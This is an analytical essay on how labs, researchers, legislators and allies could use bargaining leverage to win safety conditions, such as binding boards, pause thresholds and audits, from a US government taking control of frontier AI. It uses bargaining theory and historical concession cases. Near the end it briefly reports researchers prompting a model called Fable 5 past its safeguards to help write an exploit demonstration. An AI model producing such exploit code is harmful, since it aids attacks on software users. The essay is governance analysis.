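# Bargaining leverage to attach safety conditions when governments take control of AI labs

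## State control of AI labs and the safety conditions at stake

In the United States, private companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google own the most capable, or "frontier", AI models, employ the people who train them and mostly decide when to release them. Governments have begun to take over some of those decisions. A consolidation is any large shift of control over frontier AI from companies to a state, whether the state gives private firms binding directions or runs a single project of its own.

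A state that wants control of AI labs can seize some of what it needs, such as servers, but it will find it much harder to seize a researcher's willing work or a senator's vote. People who hold such things have leverage, meaning they can obtain concessions by withholding what the state needs. They might use it to get money, jobs, or a promise about safety, such as one that an independent board may stop a dangerous training run. What could anyone ask of a state that is taking control of frontier AI, who could ask it, and by what date?

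### Forms of control

The word "nationalization" suggests a change of owner, which is only part of the matter. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, an analysis from June 2026, puts the weight on custody of the models, authority over releases and final decision rights, and treats formal seizure as the outer edge of a continuum. From weakest to strongest, a government's options run roughly like this:

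1. Contract terms. As a customer, the government can refuse a vendor's limits on how it uses a model, which was the substance of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in early 2026. The company can still decline the sale.
2. Pre-release access. Officials test a model before the public gets it, and the company still decides what to do with it.
3. Release restrictions. Officials delay, limit or reverse a release, as they did in June 2026 with Anthropic's Fable 5.
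4. Equity stakes. The government becomes a part-owner, with whatever votes and board seats come with the shares.
5. Directed production. The government tells a firm what work to put first. The main American instrument is the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private firms to give priority to national defense orders.
6. A merged state project. The government gathers frontier development into one project under its direct control. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, studies this case. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or exceeds people in every cognitive area.)

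The order of the middle items is approximate. A 5% stake without a board seat gives the government less say over next month's model than an order to hold the model back, while a 50% stake with full voting rights gives it much more. The last two items may also be closer than they look. The Defense Production Act includes powers over the distribution of scarce supplies, and Hastings-Woodhouse points out that a president might use them to corner the necessary computing hardware. That would end large training runs outside the government's project without nationalizing any company, though whether the Act allows this without Congress or the courts is disputed.

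Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke named the middle route on this list "soft nationalization" in 2024. They expected the US government to respond to national security concerns by using one policy lever after another, choosing whichever combination gave it enough control with legal and political consequences it could accept. Their thirteen sets of levers include personnel rules, cybersecurity requirements and shareholdings. On their account, a government can control a lab without owning it, and one that can direct the security-related uses of a model may not want to run the rest of the business.

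Cheng and Katzke also thought a full takeover impractical, because several frontier labs are part of companies worth more than a trillion dollars and their work is closely tied to the companies' other products. This seems the weaker part of the case because it assumes a government with ordinary worries. Officials who believed that a private firm was about to lose control of a superhuman system would probably find a way around a valuation problem.

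The Cairo Review describes a similar path in stages. The government first gains visibility through reporting duties, model evaluations and disclosure of large computing clusters. It then moves to conditional permission, where it has a say over certain deployments and over the release of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The third stage is operational integration, with classified development and government-directed use of computing capacity. Outright nationalization becomes a serious option only if these measures fall short or in a crisis. The process could speed up if a model crosses a widely recognized danger threshold, officials learn too late about a major training run, the military comes to depend on frontier models, or there is a shock from abroad, such as a Chinese breakthrough.

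Bargaining leverage depends on how the government takes control. Merging the labs into a single project would require a great deal from many people at once, and they would know it. In a staged takeover, officials would ask for a little at each step, and once they had a reporting system or a secure facility, they would not need to ask for it again. People who saved their demands for the day of the takeover could find that most of the takeover had already happened.

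### The American position in December 2026

The United States has not taken over any AI lab. In a TIME interview on 28 September, President Trump said he would not nationalize the frontier labs (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). None of the main bills on frontier AI has become law. The forms of control the government does have are mostly in the weaker half of the list.

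The government's standing arrangement is pre-release access. An executive order of 2 June invites companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release, as Cameron (2026) reported in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*. *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* (2026), a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes the framework as voluntary. An official has since described it as final, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The word "voluntary" may understate the pressure on companies, since the Cairo Review mentions reports that several AI executives now believe the government expects early access and constant consultation around big launches.

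In June, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the largest AI firms, payable in shares, which would go into a public fund with voting rights and board representation. Three days later, Trump told reporters that the government might take stakes in companies like OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had been pitching a government stake to officials well before Sanders went public, and cites a Cato Institute estimate that the administration already holds stakes in roughly 20 private companies. By July, Altman was floating a figure of 5% from each leading AI company, according to a Financial Times report cited by Moon (2026) in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* a stake. That month, PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed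 Government Stake in Firm* (2026) reported that the two had not discussed a stake in Anthropic. In the autumn, Trump said "I might" about taking stakes in AI companies, with the government's 10% of the chipmaker Intel as his model.

These proposals would give very different degrees of influence over safety. A fund with half the shares and seats on the board could press for safety rules from inside the company. A five percent stake is mainly a financial holding, and it could work against safety, since a part-owner loses money whenever the company pauses a profitable model.

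The newest body is the Super Intelligence Force, a task force named after Trump's preferred term for AI. It is led by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, Federal Trade Commission Chairman Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon technology chief Emil Michael and federal personnel director Scott Kupor. The task force had no statutory authority, budget or place in government when Trump named its leaders, as Stan noted in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (2026). Its job includes outreach to AI companies, infrastructure providers, public interest groups and religious organizations, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

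The Force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day window for settling how the government should handle AI, Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. The window closes on 12 February 2027. The first meeting commissioned a report on AI risk and discussed no new laws or rules. Michael is to build a system for labs to report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get around a model's safeguards), which is part of the visibility stage. The Force cannot compel anyone, but its leaders run agencies that can, and Ferguson has an open investigation into OpenAI and Anthropic. Mid-February is the closest thing to a deadline for anyone seeking safety conditions, because after that officials will be defending an approach rather than choosing one.

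### For, against, and on terms

Supporters of public ownership give different reasons for it. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not hold. In a follow-up, *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), Ackerman argues that the owners should get next to nothing for it. Sanders argues that the trillions in wealth that AI creates should improve everyone's life.

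On the other side, Adam Thierer writes in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that every major technological revolution brings calls for central management or state ownership, always in the name of safety, security, jobs or shared wealth. David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, fears more specifically that nationalization would speed up a fusion of corporations and government that is already under way, and could leave Americans with a Chinese-style social credit system, according to remarks quoted by Lichtenberg. Supporters of public ownership need to answer this concern, because a state that alone holds the most capable AI is dangerous, whatever one thinks of the present owners.

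A third view would accept consolidation under certain conditions. Hastings-Woodhouse comes closest to this view but takes no position on whether centralization is likely or desirable. The best argument for it is that companies racing one another have reason to weaken their safeguards. Anthropic's safety policy, as it stood in 2025, allowed the company to lower its own safeguards if a less cautious developer was outpacing it. A single project could apply one set of limits to all frontier work in the country. It could also protect model weights from foreign spies, which private labs may be unable to do without government help.

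The race between countries would continue even if a government merged its domestic labs. Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that fear of being overtaken by an adversary might lead the project to tolerate some risk of catastrophe, and a merged project would have no domestic rival to show that a slower approach can work. Much therefore depends on whether anyone can hold the state to safety conditions. Opponents of consolidation also have a stake in this, because if they expect to lose the main argument, they can still push for those conditions.

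### What a safety condition is

A safety condition is a commitment the state makes about how the project will limit danger, in return for something the state needs. Compensating shareholders for their consent is not a safety condition, because it doesn't limit danger. A pause rule that an agency adopts voluntarily may limit danger, but it isn't a safety condition either, because the agency owes it to nobody and can drop it without breaking a bargain.

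Hastings-Woodhouse proposes seven safety features for a government project, drawing on interviews with specialists in AI safety and governance. Hastings-Woodhouse offers them as design advice to a government, but a company or a legislator could demand the same features in a bargain. Three of them show how much the burden on the state can vary.

A board with binding authority would limit discretion the most. Congress would give a civilian-led board of technical experts the legal power to approve or forbid training a large model at a new scale of computing and using a finished model inside the project for specified kinds of research. The technical teams would have to argue their case before training began, after its main phase, before internal use, and whenever they wanted to give the model wider access. A supermajority would have to agree each time, so on a board of five with a two-thirds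 rule, two members could stop the project.

American precedents mostly fall short of this. The Interim Committee of 1945, which advised the president on atomic energy, consulted four physicists, but it did not give them full membership and was free to ignore their advice. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board has up to five expert members, whom the president appoints and the Senate confirms. The Department of Energy must respond to their recommendations but may reject them. The five commissioners who head the Nuclear Regulatory Commission are a closer match, because they set binding rules for reactors. Hastings-Woodhouse would keep the AI board out of strategy, so that it could halt a model but not decide how to negotiate with a rival power afterwards. That separation is hard to maintain, because worry about the rival will affect any judgment of how much risk is acceptable.

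Pause thresholds slow the state down. The project would define in advance the capabilities at which development or deployment must stop until the staff have effective protections in place. Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run immediately, but longer halts would need increasingly senior approval, with the board making the final decision. To restart, the team would have to present a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that continuing is acceptably safe. Nobody yet knows how to write a full safety case for systems much more advanced than those of 2025, so Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that pauses are likely. A state that accepts this condition should expect to stop at some point, perhaps while a rival continues. It also accepts some risk that staff will sabotage the project by halting work under a pretext.

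The state can agree to thresholds and give up very little, because many existing tests measure abilities well below the catastrophic level, and the tests for extreme capabilities that Hastings-Woodhouse wants would be costly to run and still need research. A threshold has no effect if nobody can measure whether it has been crossed. Anyone who asks for a duty to pause therefore also has to ask for the tests, and for a rule that applies until they exist. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes such a rule, under which clear evidence that a mature science of evaluation will not arrive in time would itself trigger a pause.

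Audit is the least burdensome of the three. An internal audit team would check whether the project follows its own safety rules and whether the rules work, and a separate team would estimate the probability of catastrophe at each checkpoint. One option is a special inspector general, like the one Congress created for the reconstruction of Afghanistan. Inspectors general can already demand records and issue subpoenas, and the defense secretary must send Congress their findings twice a year, with a public version that omits security-sensitive material. Audits would do little to slow training runs, but the state would lose some secrecy and would find the risk of disaster harder to ignore once there was a written estimate. Auditors cannot stop anything themselves, and these would work inside the body they were auditing.

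### Who could ask for one

Four groups hold something that a government needs when it consolidates control of AI labs. The AI companies can withhold their knowledge of how their systems work, as well as their help in moving those systems onto government machines and maintaining smooth relations with suppliers and customers. The cloud providers that host the models also belong in this group. Amazon's cloud division reportedly alerted officials to the problem with Fable 5, and The Cairo Review concludes that labs, cloud firms and government may come to share control over releases. But labs also want the government's help with chips, electricity, permits and foreign markets, and a company that threatens to withhold cooperation could lose that help.

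Researchers and engineers can withhold their work even when their employer has agreed to all the government's terms. The Cairo Review makes this point about China, where the state has far more power to compel them. It argues that a nationalized lab that lost its best researchers could fall behind even with privileged access to state computing.

Members of Congress can withhold votes for money and for legal authority. A swing voter, whose support decides whether a measure passes, can demand conditions in exchange for that support. Legislators are also the only people on this list who can create some of the conditions themselves, such as a board with binding power over the project, which requires an act of Congress.

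Allied governments can withhold supplies, above all advanced chips and the machines that make them. But they have no vote on how Washington runs the project, so they can win safety conditions only through an agreement between governments.

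## How bargaining power is measured and why it declines

Any of these groups can ask for a safety condition, and the state can refuse. The outcome depends mostly on how much the state would lose without what the group holds. Economists have built models of this kind of standoff since 1950, and these models give a rough formula for how demanding a condition a group can obtain, and for how long.

### Walking away

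*The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) considers two people who can both gain by cooperating but have more than one way to do it. It measures each person's gain relative to what they would have without cooperating. Neither will accept a deal that leaves them worse off than that, so these two walk-away payoffs set the range of possible agreements.

To pick one agreement out of that range, Nash assumed that both people are rational, equally skilled at bargaining and fully informed about what the other wants. He also required that there be no other deal both would prefer, that two people in identical positions gain equally, and that removing options they would not have chosen make no difference to the outcome. Since one person's satisfaction can't be measured on the same scale as another's, the only rule that meets these requirements is to choose the deal that maximizes the product of the two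 people's gains.

In Nash's example, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in return for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 units of satisfaction and Jack gains 5, and no other swap makes the product of their gains larger. If they could also pay each other money, they would end up with equal profits. A safety condition given in return for a lab's help is closer to the barter, since the state gives time or discretion and the lab gives expertise.

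Suppose a government expects 100 units of value from a project with a lab's willing help, and 70 from its best alternative, perhaps a weaker supplier or a fresh start. The difference of 30 is the value of consent, or G. The condition the lab wants would reduce the project's value to the government by some amount c, through delay or lost freedom to act. The government would do better to refuse if c is more than 30. If the lab loses nothing by walking away, and its own gain grows in proportion to c, Nash's rule sets c at 15, the value that maximizes c × (30 − c).

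Most labs would lose something by walking away, since they need the government's help too. If a lab would lose 10 on the same scale, its gain from a deal is c + 10. The product (c + 10) × (30 − c) is largest at c = 10, so the lab has to settle for a condition a third smaller.

### Waiting

Nash's rule picks an outcome without describing how people reach it. In 1982, Ariel Rubinstein modeled the bargaining process itself. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) compares his model to trading in a bazaar. Two people take turns proposing how to split a dollar, for as many rounds as they like, and every refusal delays the money. The first person values a dollar received one round later at δ₁ dollars today, where δ₁ is a little less than 1, and the second values it at δ₂.

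Each person will accept any offer at least as good as what they would get by refusing, so the other has no reason to offer more. If x is the first person's share when the first proposes, and y is the second person's share when the second proposes, then x = 1 − δ₂y and y = 1 − δ₁x. Solving for x gives x = (1 − δ₂) / (1 − δ₁δ₂). They settle in the first round because both can work out what they would get by waiting.

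When the rounds are very short, going first stops being an advantage. The first side's share becomes r₂ / (r₁ + r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the rates at which delay reduces the value of a deal to the first and second sides. If that value falls by 3% a month for a government and 1% for a lab, the lab gets three quarters of what they are dividing. If the rates are reversed, the lab gets one quarter. In a version where each round instead costs each side a fixed sum, the side with the lower cost gets all or nearly all of what they are dividing, however small the difference in cost.

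It is hard to say in general whether the government or the company is in the greater hurry. A government that fears a Chinese breakthrough loses something with every month of argument, and so does a company with idle data centers and investors to pay. If talks continue past the February deadline, anyone who wants safety conditions from the Super Intelligence Force probably loses more than the officials do.

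People also settle because talks can collapse for reasons that neither side controls, such as an election or a leak. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) presents one model in which impatience drives the parties to agree and another in which the risk of breakdown does. In both, the outcome approaches Nash's solution as the pressure to settle becomes very small. When breakdown is the main worry, patience matters less and the two sides' bargaining power is closer to equal.

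### Refusing credibly

A threat to refuse gives leverage only if the person making it would carry it out. A researcher who threatens to resign unless the project accepts an outside review has leverage if she would rather leave than stay without the review. If her managers know she would stay anyway, they can ignore her.

A good outside offer may not increase what a side gets from bargaining. Suppose two sides would split 100 equally, and then one receives an outside offer worth 30. Economists used to give each side the value of its alternative and divide the rest equally, which gives that side 65. A strategic analysis leaves it at 50, because it would not give up 50 to take 30. An offer of 60 would change the result, since the other side would have to match it and keep only 40. *An Outside Option Experiment* (Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, 1989) tested both approaches on people, and the prediction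 that an outside option matters only if someone would take it performed well against the older method.

The state's own alternatives affect how much of G a lab can get in the same way. The even split of 30 assumed that the government receives the value of its second-best course during the talks, for example by running an older model. If it could get the 70 only by ending the talks for good, the lab would need to leave it just 70, and could hold out for a condition that lowers the government's payoff by nearly 30. Small changes in procedure also matter. In one version of the model, a bargainer can walk out as soon as the other side rejects an offer, without waiting for a counteroffer. Several outcomes then become possible, including some in which a bargainer succeeds by declaring an offer final.

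In practice, officials rarely know whether a threat is sincere. A bargainer in a weak position has reason to imitate a strong one, so the strong one needs to prove its position by doing something a weak one would be unwilling to do. A company might turn down a large contract, and a researcher might actually leave. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein warn that models with hidden information allow a huge number of outcomes and that theorists had found no reliable way to choose among them.

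A public demand is another way to gain credibility, because backing down in public is embarrassing. Vincent Crawford modeled this in 1982, with bargainers who do not know in advance how much backing down will hurt them. The talks sometimes end in deadlock, and making it more painful to back down does not necessarily make deadlock less common. A chief executive who announces a red line on television therefore risks losing the deal for everyone who wanted one.

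### A working formula

These results fit, roughly, into one line. A safety condition that costs the state c is obtainable at time t while

c ≤ θ · G(t)

where G(t) is the value of consent at that time and θ, a number between 0 and 1, is the holder's share of it. (The holder is whoever has the thing the state needs.) Patience, a credible threat and a bearable fallback raise θ. Better substitutes lower G.

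In an illustrative case, G starts at 30, θ is 0.5 and G halves every four months. The holder can obtain a condition costing up to 15 on the first day, 7.5 after four months and 3.75 after eight. A condition costing 5 can be obtained until about month 6.3. The table repeats this calculation for three of the safety features that Hastings-Woodhouse proposes, using invented costs ranked by how much each feature would burden the state.

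| Condition | Illustrative cost to the state | Obtainable until about |
|---|---|---|
| A board that can forbid training runs | 10 | month 2.3 |
| A duty to pause at set thresholds | 5 | month 6.3 |
| An internal audit team | 2 | month 11.6 |

The strongest condition has the earliest deadline, so a group that plans to work up from modest requests to a binding board will probably ask for the board too late. Even if harder bargaining let the holder capture all of G instead of half, the deadline for the pause rule would be only four months later, at month 10.3. If G halved every eight months instead of every four, the deadline would be month 12.7.

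The steady halving is an assumption, and other patterns are just as plausible. Suppose the state needs 12 months to find a working substitute for what the holder withholds (the replacement time) and loses 2.5 each month without one, so consent is again worth 30 on the first day. If the state starts work on the substitute at once, G falls by 2.5 a month, the pause rule is obtainable until month 8, and by month 12 the holder has nothing left to bargain with. Replacement time is probably the first thing to estimate in a real case, because people inside a lab or an agency may have a fair idea of it, while nobody can measure G directly.

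The cost c is what officials perceive it to be. A president who thinks a pause would hand the lead to China will put it very high, and one who fears losing control of a superhuman system might put it close to zero. Persuasion can therefore partly substitute for leverage, because evidence that halves c gains as much time as doubling θ.

The formula describes two parties, and adding more makes prediction much harder. Avner Shaked showed that when three reasonably patient players take turns proposing how to divide a cake, and all must agree, any division can be the outcome. A real consolidation would involve several labs, two chambers of Congress and a few allies, so the dates in the example are not precise predictions.

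### Rival suppliers

A second supplier can end a holder's leverage in a day. The government in the example gets 100 with the lab's help and 70 without it. If a rival now offers help worth 95 and asks for no safety conditions, G drops from 30 to 5. With θ at 0.5, the lab can't obtain any condition that lowers the government's payoff by more than 2.5, so it loses the chance to secure the pause rule months earlier than it would have without the rival. The Pentagon looked to other suppliers in this way when it began replacing Claude.

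How much a rival weakens a lab's leverage depends on how the government conducts the talks. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein compare several models in which one seller faces two buyers, one of whom values the goods more highly. A government choosing between two labs is in the seller's position. When both buyers can bid at once and their valuations are close, the price ends up near the lower valuation. When the seller telephones one buyer at a time, the price is the same as if the buyer with the lower valuation did not exist. A lab therefore has more reason to worry about an open tender than about a rumor that officials are also talking to someone else.

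A lab's leverage also depends on what its rival asks for. A buyer's fallback in talks with one seller is whatever it can get from the other, a dependence that the economists Burguet and Caminal include in their model of bargaining. If the rival lab insists on the same pause rule, the government can escape the rule only by doing without both labs, which brings it back to 70, so the value of their joint consent is still 30. Labs that hold to a common condition keep leverage that each would lose alone, although competitors who agree to refuse business together may be breaking antitrust law. The arrangement is also fragile, because the first lab to drop the condition can expect to win the contract.

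### Why the value of consent falls

Even without a rival, G tends to fall, because cooperating makes the holder less necessary. A company cannot easily take back systems it has installed in a government facility. Once engineers explain how they train a model, others can use that knowledge without them, and the officials and contractors who work beside them learn to do their work.

Secrecy also makes it harder to bargain well. Once a project is classified, legislators and companies outside it cannot tell how much progress the state has made, so they cannot estimate G. They may ask for too much and lose everything, or settle for too little because officials say the work is nearly finished.

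As a project grows, more people also gain an interest in keeping it going, such as contractors, staff, and legislators whose districts receive the money. A pause would hurt all of them, which raises the political cost of granting one. If the cost of the pause rule in the example doubled each year while G fell as before, the deadline would move from month 6.3 to about month 4.8.

The economist Raymond Vernon described the best-known case of this decline in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), which he called the obsolescing bargain. He was writing about multinational companies that extract raw materials in foreign countries. *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) sets out the steps. At first the company has the advantage because it can invest elsewhere and has skills the host country lacks, so the government offers attractive terms. Then the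 company builds a mine, which it cannot move. Its methods spread to local firms, some of which could eventually run the mine themselves. If profits turn out higher than anyone expected and flow abroad, the government starts to think it made a poor deal. It asks for higher taxes, then for more, and in the extreme case takes the mine.

Economists call the general form of this a hold-up problem. One party makes an investment that is worth little anywhere else, and the other party then uses this to demand better terms. *Granting and Renegotiating Infrastructure Concessions* (Guasch 2004), a World Bank study, gives the example of a mayor running for reelection who refuses to honor the rise in water charges the city had agreed with a private operator. Investors who anticipate this risk ask for higher returns at the start. The risk adds 2 to 6 percentage points to the cost of capital, depending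 on the country and the sector, and a 5-point increase can cut what an investor will pay for a concession by 35%.

A lab that expects the same treatment can also ask for more at the start, or hand over its knowledge in stages and keep the most useful part until the government has kept its promises. Staging is the better protection because it keeps G from collapsing on the day the lab signs. Allies face the same problem. Britain's value to the United States as an atomic partner declined in much this way in the 1940s.

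### Promises from a state that will be stronger later

Holders would not need to worry about any of this if they could rely on the state to keep its word. Political scientists who study war have explained why such a promise may be worth little. War harms both sides, so there is usually some settlement that both would prefer to fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) gives two reasons why rational leaders may still fail to reach one. They may have private information about their strength and resolve, and a reason to lie about it. Or they may see a settlement that both prefer but be unable to commit credibly to upholding it.

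*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) showed how a shift in power produces the second difficulty. Suppose a state is weak today but will be strong tomorrow. To avoid a fight now, it has to offer its opponent at least as much as the opponent could get by using its strength now. Much of that offer consists of future payments, and if the balance of power shifts far and fast enough, the state is certain to want to stop paying once it is strong. The opponent foresees this and uses its power while it still has it, even though both sides end up worse off than if the promise had been believable.

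A government that is consolidating control of AI is in the position of the rising state, and the holder's bargaining power is temporary. Suppose the government accepts a pause rule on the first day that leaves it worse off by 5. By month 6.3 it would no longer grant such a rule. It still has a reason to honor the one it granted, as long as the holder would respond to a breach by withdrawing help worth more than 5. It loses that reason at about month 10.3, when G itself falls to 5. From then on the government gains by dropping the rule, even if its officials made the promise sincerely, and later officials may not feel bound by it at all. People want a pause rule mainly for the most capable systems, which the project would probably build after that date.

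Powell (2004), in *The Inefficient Use of Power*, found the same mechanism in studies of revolutions, civil wars, high public debt and policy insulation. Policy insulation is the closest parallel to a safety condition. Politicians who expect to lose power sometimes design an agency so that their successors cannot easily redirect it, and accept that it will work less well. A holder might make the same trade by choosing a smaller condition with a lock-in device over a larger one that rests on goodwill. A lock-in device is a legal, financial or technical arrangement that makes the condition difficult or expensive to drop.

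Governments keep many promises that they could gain by breaking, because they expect to want something from other people later, and those people would demand more from a government with a reputation for cheating. This restraint probably weakens as a government's control becomes more complete. When it buys from five labs, each lab can watch how it treats the other four. Once it has merged the labs into one project, it needs future cooperation from fewer people.

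### What happened to earlier bargains

The early 1970s seemed to prove Vernon right, as governments in developing countries nationalized one foreign mine and oil field after another. But some companies fared better than others. In 1971, Chile took over the copper operations of two American firms, Kennecott and Anaconda. Kennecott, which had built up allies inside Chile and abroad, got nearly full compensation, while Anaconda, which had no domestic allies, got nothing. Allies who would suffer from a breach can evidently make it more expensive for the government. Even so, Kennecott lost its mines, and compensation is a poor model for safety because paying a lab does not replace a pause rule that the state has dropped.

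Guasch's data on more than 1,000 concessions granted in Latin America and the Caribbean between 1985 and 2000 fit less well with the idea that the state always becomes the stronger party. A concession is a contract under which a private firm runs a public service, such as a port or a water system, for a fixed term. The parties renegotiated 30% of these contracts, or 41.5% excluding telecommunications, where most projects were outright sales. Renegotiation came on average 2.2 years after the award, though the contracts were meant to run for 15 to 30 years. Firms requested 61% of the renegotiations, governments requested 26%, and the two requested the rest jointly.

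Firms usually gained from renegotiation. In 69% of renegotiated contracts they won delays to promised investments, and in 62% they won higher charges to customers. Guasch describes this as hold-up in the opposite direction from the usual one. Before the contract was awarded, the government could set conditions because several firms were competing. Afterwards, one firm ran the city's water and knew far more about it than the regulator did. The government's losses in these renegotiations were largely the conditions it had obtained while it could still choose among firms.

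In the concessions, terms moved against whichever side could no longer replace the other. Differences between sectors support this reading. The parties renegotiated 74% of water and sanitation contracts but under 10% of electricity contracts. Guasch attributes the gap partly to competition, because a government that could turn to other power companies could refuse a firm's demands. In a merged AI project, labs and researchers would be unable to replace the state, because it would be the only employer and customer for frontier work in the country. The conditions they had won from it would therefore be at risk.

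Guasch also found that, outside telecommunications, governments and firms reopened 46% of contracts awarded by competitive bidding but only 8% of those negotiated one to one. Firms that negotiated directly got better terms at the start and had less to gain by reopening them, while some winning bidders had presumably promised whatever it took to win. A state in a hurry to secure labs' cooperation might make similar promises. A condition that officials think they can accept in the long run may well last longer than a tougher one they agreed to only to get the deal done.

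Contract design also mattered. The renegotiation rate was 17% where a regulatory agency existed and 61% where none did. It was 17% where the rules were set in law and 40% where they were set only in the contract. These are simple comparisons, and countries with working regulators surely differ in other ways, but the gaps are large.

Companies can also regain leverage. Kobrin (1987), in *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries*, examined 563 subsidiaries of American manufacturers in 49 countries and did not find the built-in decline that Vernon had seen in natural resources. Power could shift to the host country when the technology was mature, but when the technology kept changing and production spread across borders, the companies' bargaining power declined very slowly and could even increase. Kobrin measured bargaining success by the parent company's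 ownership share in the subsidiary, which is a crude measure of control.

Case studies collected by Eden and colleagues show the same pattern. The Mexican government had the most bargaining power when foreign carmakers first wanted access to its market. The carmakers gained power once they had built ties with local suppliers and dealers and could offer further technology. In India between 1973 and 1985, foreign firms with more advanced technology were better at keeping their terms through repeated negotiations. Oil companies in Canada defeated a national energy program by moving their rigs out, canceling new investment and enlisting the US government. They could not recover what they had already spent, but the Canadian government still wanted them to invest more.

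A trained frontier AI model is like the mine, because a state with a copy of the weights and the machines to run them can use it without asking its makers again. The ability to build the next model is more like the car factory. Suppose that in the running example the government needs a new model every six months, only the lab can build it, and G returns to 30 each time. The most the lab can obtain then never falls below about 5.3, so it can still obtain the pause rule for as long as the cycle lasts. Merging the labs would end the cycle for the companies, because the merged project would build the next model itself. The leverage would pass to the researchers and engineers who know how to build it, until the state could find or train others.

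## What a government can take without consent

In the running example, the government expects 100 with a lab's willing help and 70 without it. The 70 depends largely on the law. If officials could order a company to hand over its model and computers, they might get 85 without its consent, and the value of consent would fall from 30 to 15. A lab that captured half of that could obtain a condition that lowers the government's payoff by at most 7.5. It could not obtain a binding board, which lowers the payoff by 10, even on the first day, and the deadline for a pause rule would move from month 6.3 to about month 2.3.

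An order can also weaken a lab's bargaining position without giving the government anything, by increasing what the lab would lose if it refused. Under Nash's rule, a lab that would lose 20 by walking away gets a condition that reduces the government's gain by 5, while a lab that would lose 30 gets no condition. Most powers American officials now hold over AI companies are better suited to hurting a lab than to replacing it.

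### Orders under the Defense Production Act

A priority order under the Defense Production Act could give a defense agency first claim on a lab's computing capacity, whether or not the lab wanted the contract. The lab normally has 10 or 15 working days to accept or reject the order, depending on its rating. Willful refusal is a crime punishable by up to a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. The fine would be negligible for a frontier lab, but its executives would take the prison term seriously. The government can also ask a court for an injunction.

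The government can also use the Act to demand information. In 2023 the Biden administration used it to make developers of powerful models report safety-test results and large computing clusters, according to The Cairo Review. The Trump administration has used it for more traditional purposes, such as relieving bottlenecks in munitions production, according to CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*.

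Lawyers disagree about whether an order can make a company produce something it does not sell. The regulations let a supplier reject an order for an item it does not supply or a service it does not perform. A lab could argue that its model without safeguards is a different product, and the government could answer that it is the same model with different settings.

The Act does not allow officials to seize the lab itself. The original version let the government requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. To control the civilian market for a material, the president must first find that it is scarce and essential to national defense. A bill before the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would cap such control at one year, with one extension of up to 180 days. Under that cap, a government that used the Act to corner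 computing hardware would have about 18 months, which might be enough given how quickly frontier models go out of date.

Most of the Act is also temporary. Those provisions lapsed in October and November 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) reports that Congress later moved their expiry from January to September 2026. A single sentence in a stopgap spending law then moved it to 11 December 2026 (Congressional Record, 2026). As of 5 December, the provisions have six days left unless Congress acts again. The House bill would renew them for five years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*. Renewals tend to be attached to laws that few members want to block. GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that the stopgap passed the Senate by 90 votes to 6 and the House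 by 370 to 48.

A lapse in the Act would give a lab only limited relief, because the sunset clause keeps existing contracts and obligations in force, as the law firm Haynes Boone explains. Any broad orders officials had placed with the labs before the deadline would still bind them, even if officials could no longer issue new ones.

### The export order of June 2026

Export controls work much faster. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that it needs a license for a particular activity. Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and Just Security considers the 2018 Act the most likely basis for Commerce's action against Anthropic.

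On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of partners working on cyberdefense. Amazon researchers found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Officials learned of the finding. They asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted, according to a Politico report cited in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

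Anthropic received a US government letter at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The letter barred all foreign nationals, including those who worked for Anthropic, from using Fable 5 and a second model, inside or outside the United States. The law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

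Anthropic complied but disputed the reasons. It said that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that the vulnerabilities were minor and already known. It later found that every other model it tested, including several older and weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. The company argued that no developer could release a new model if the government applied this standard to everyone. This is Anthropic's account, and the government has published little to compare it with.

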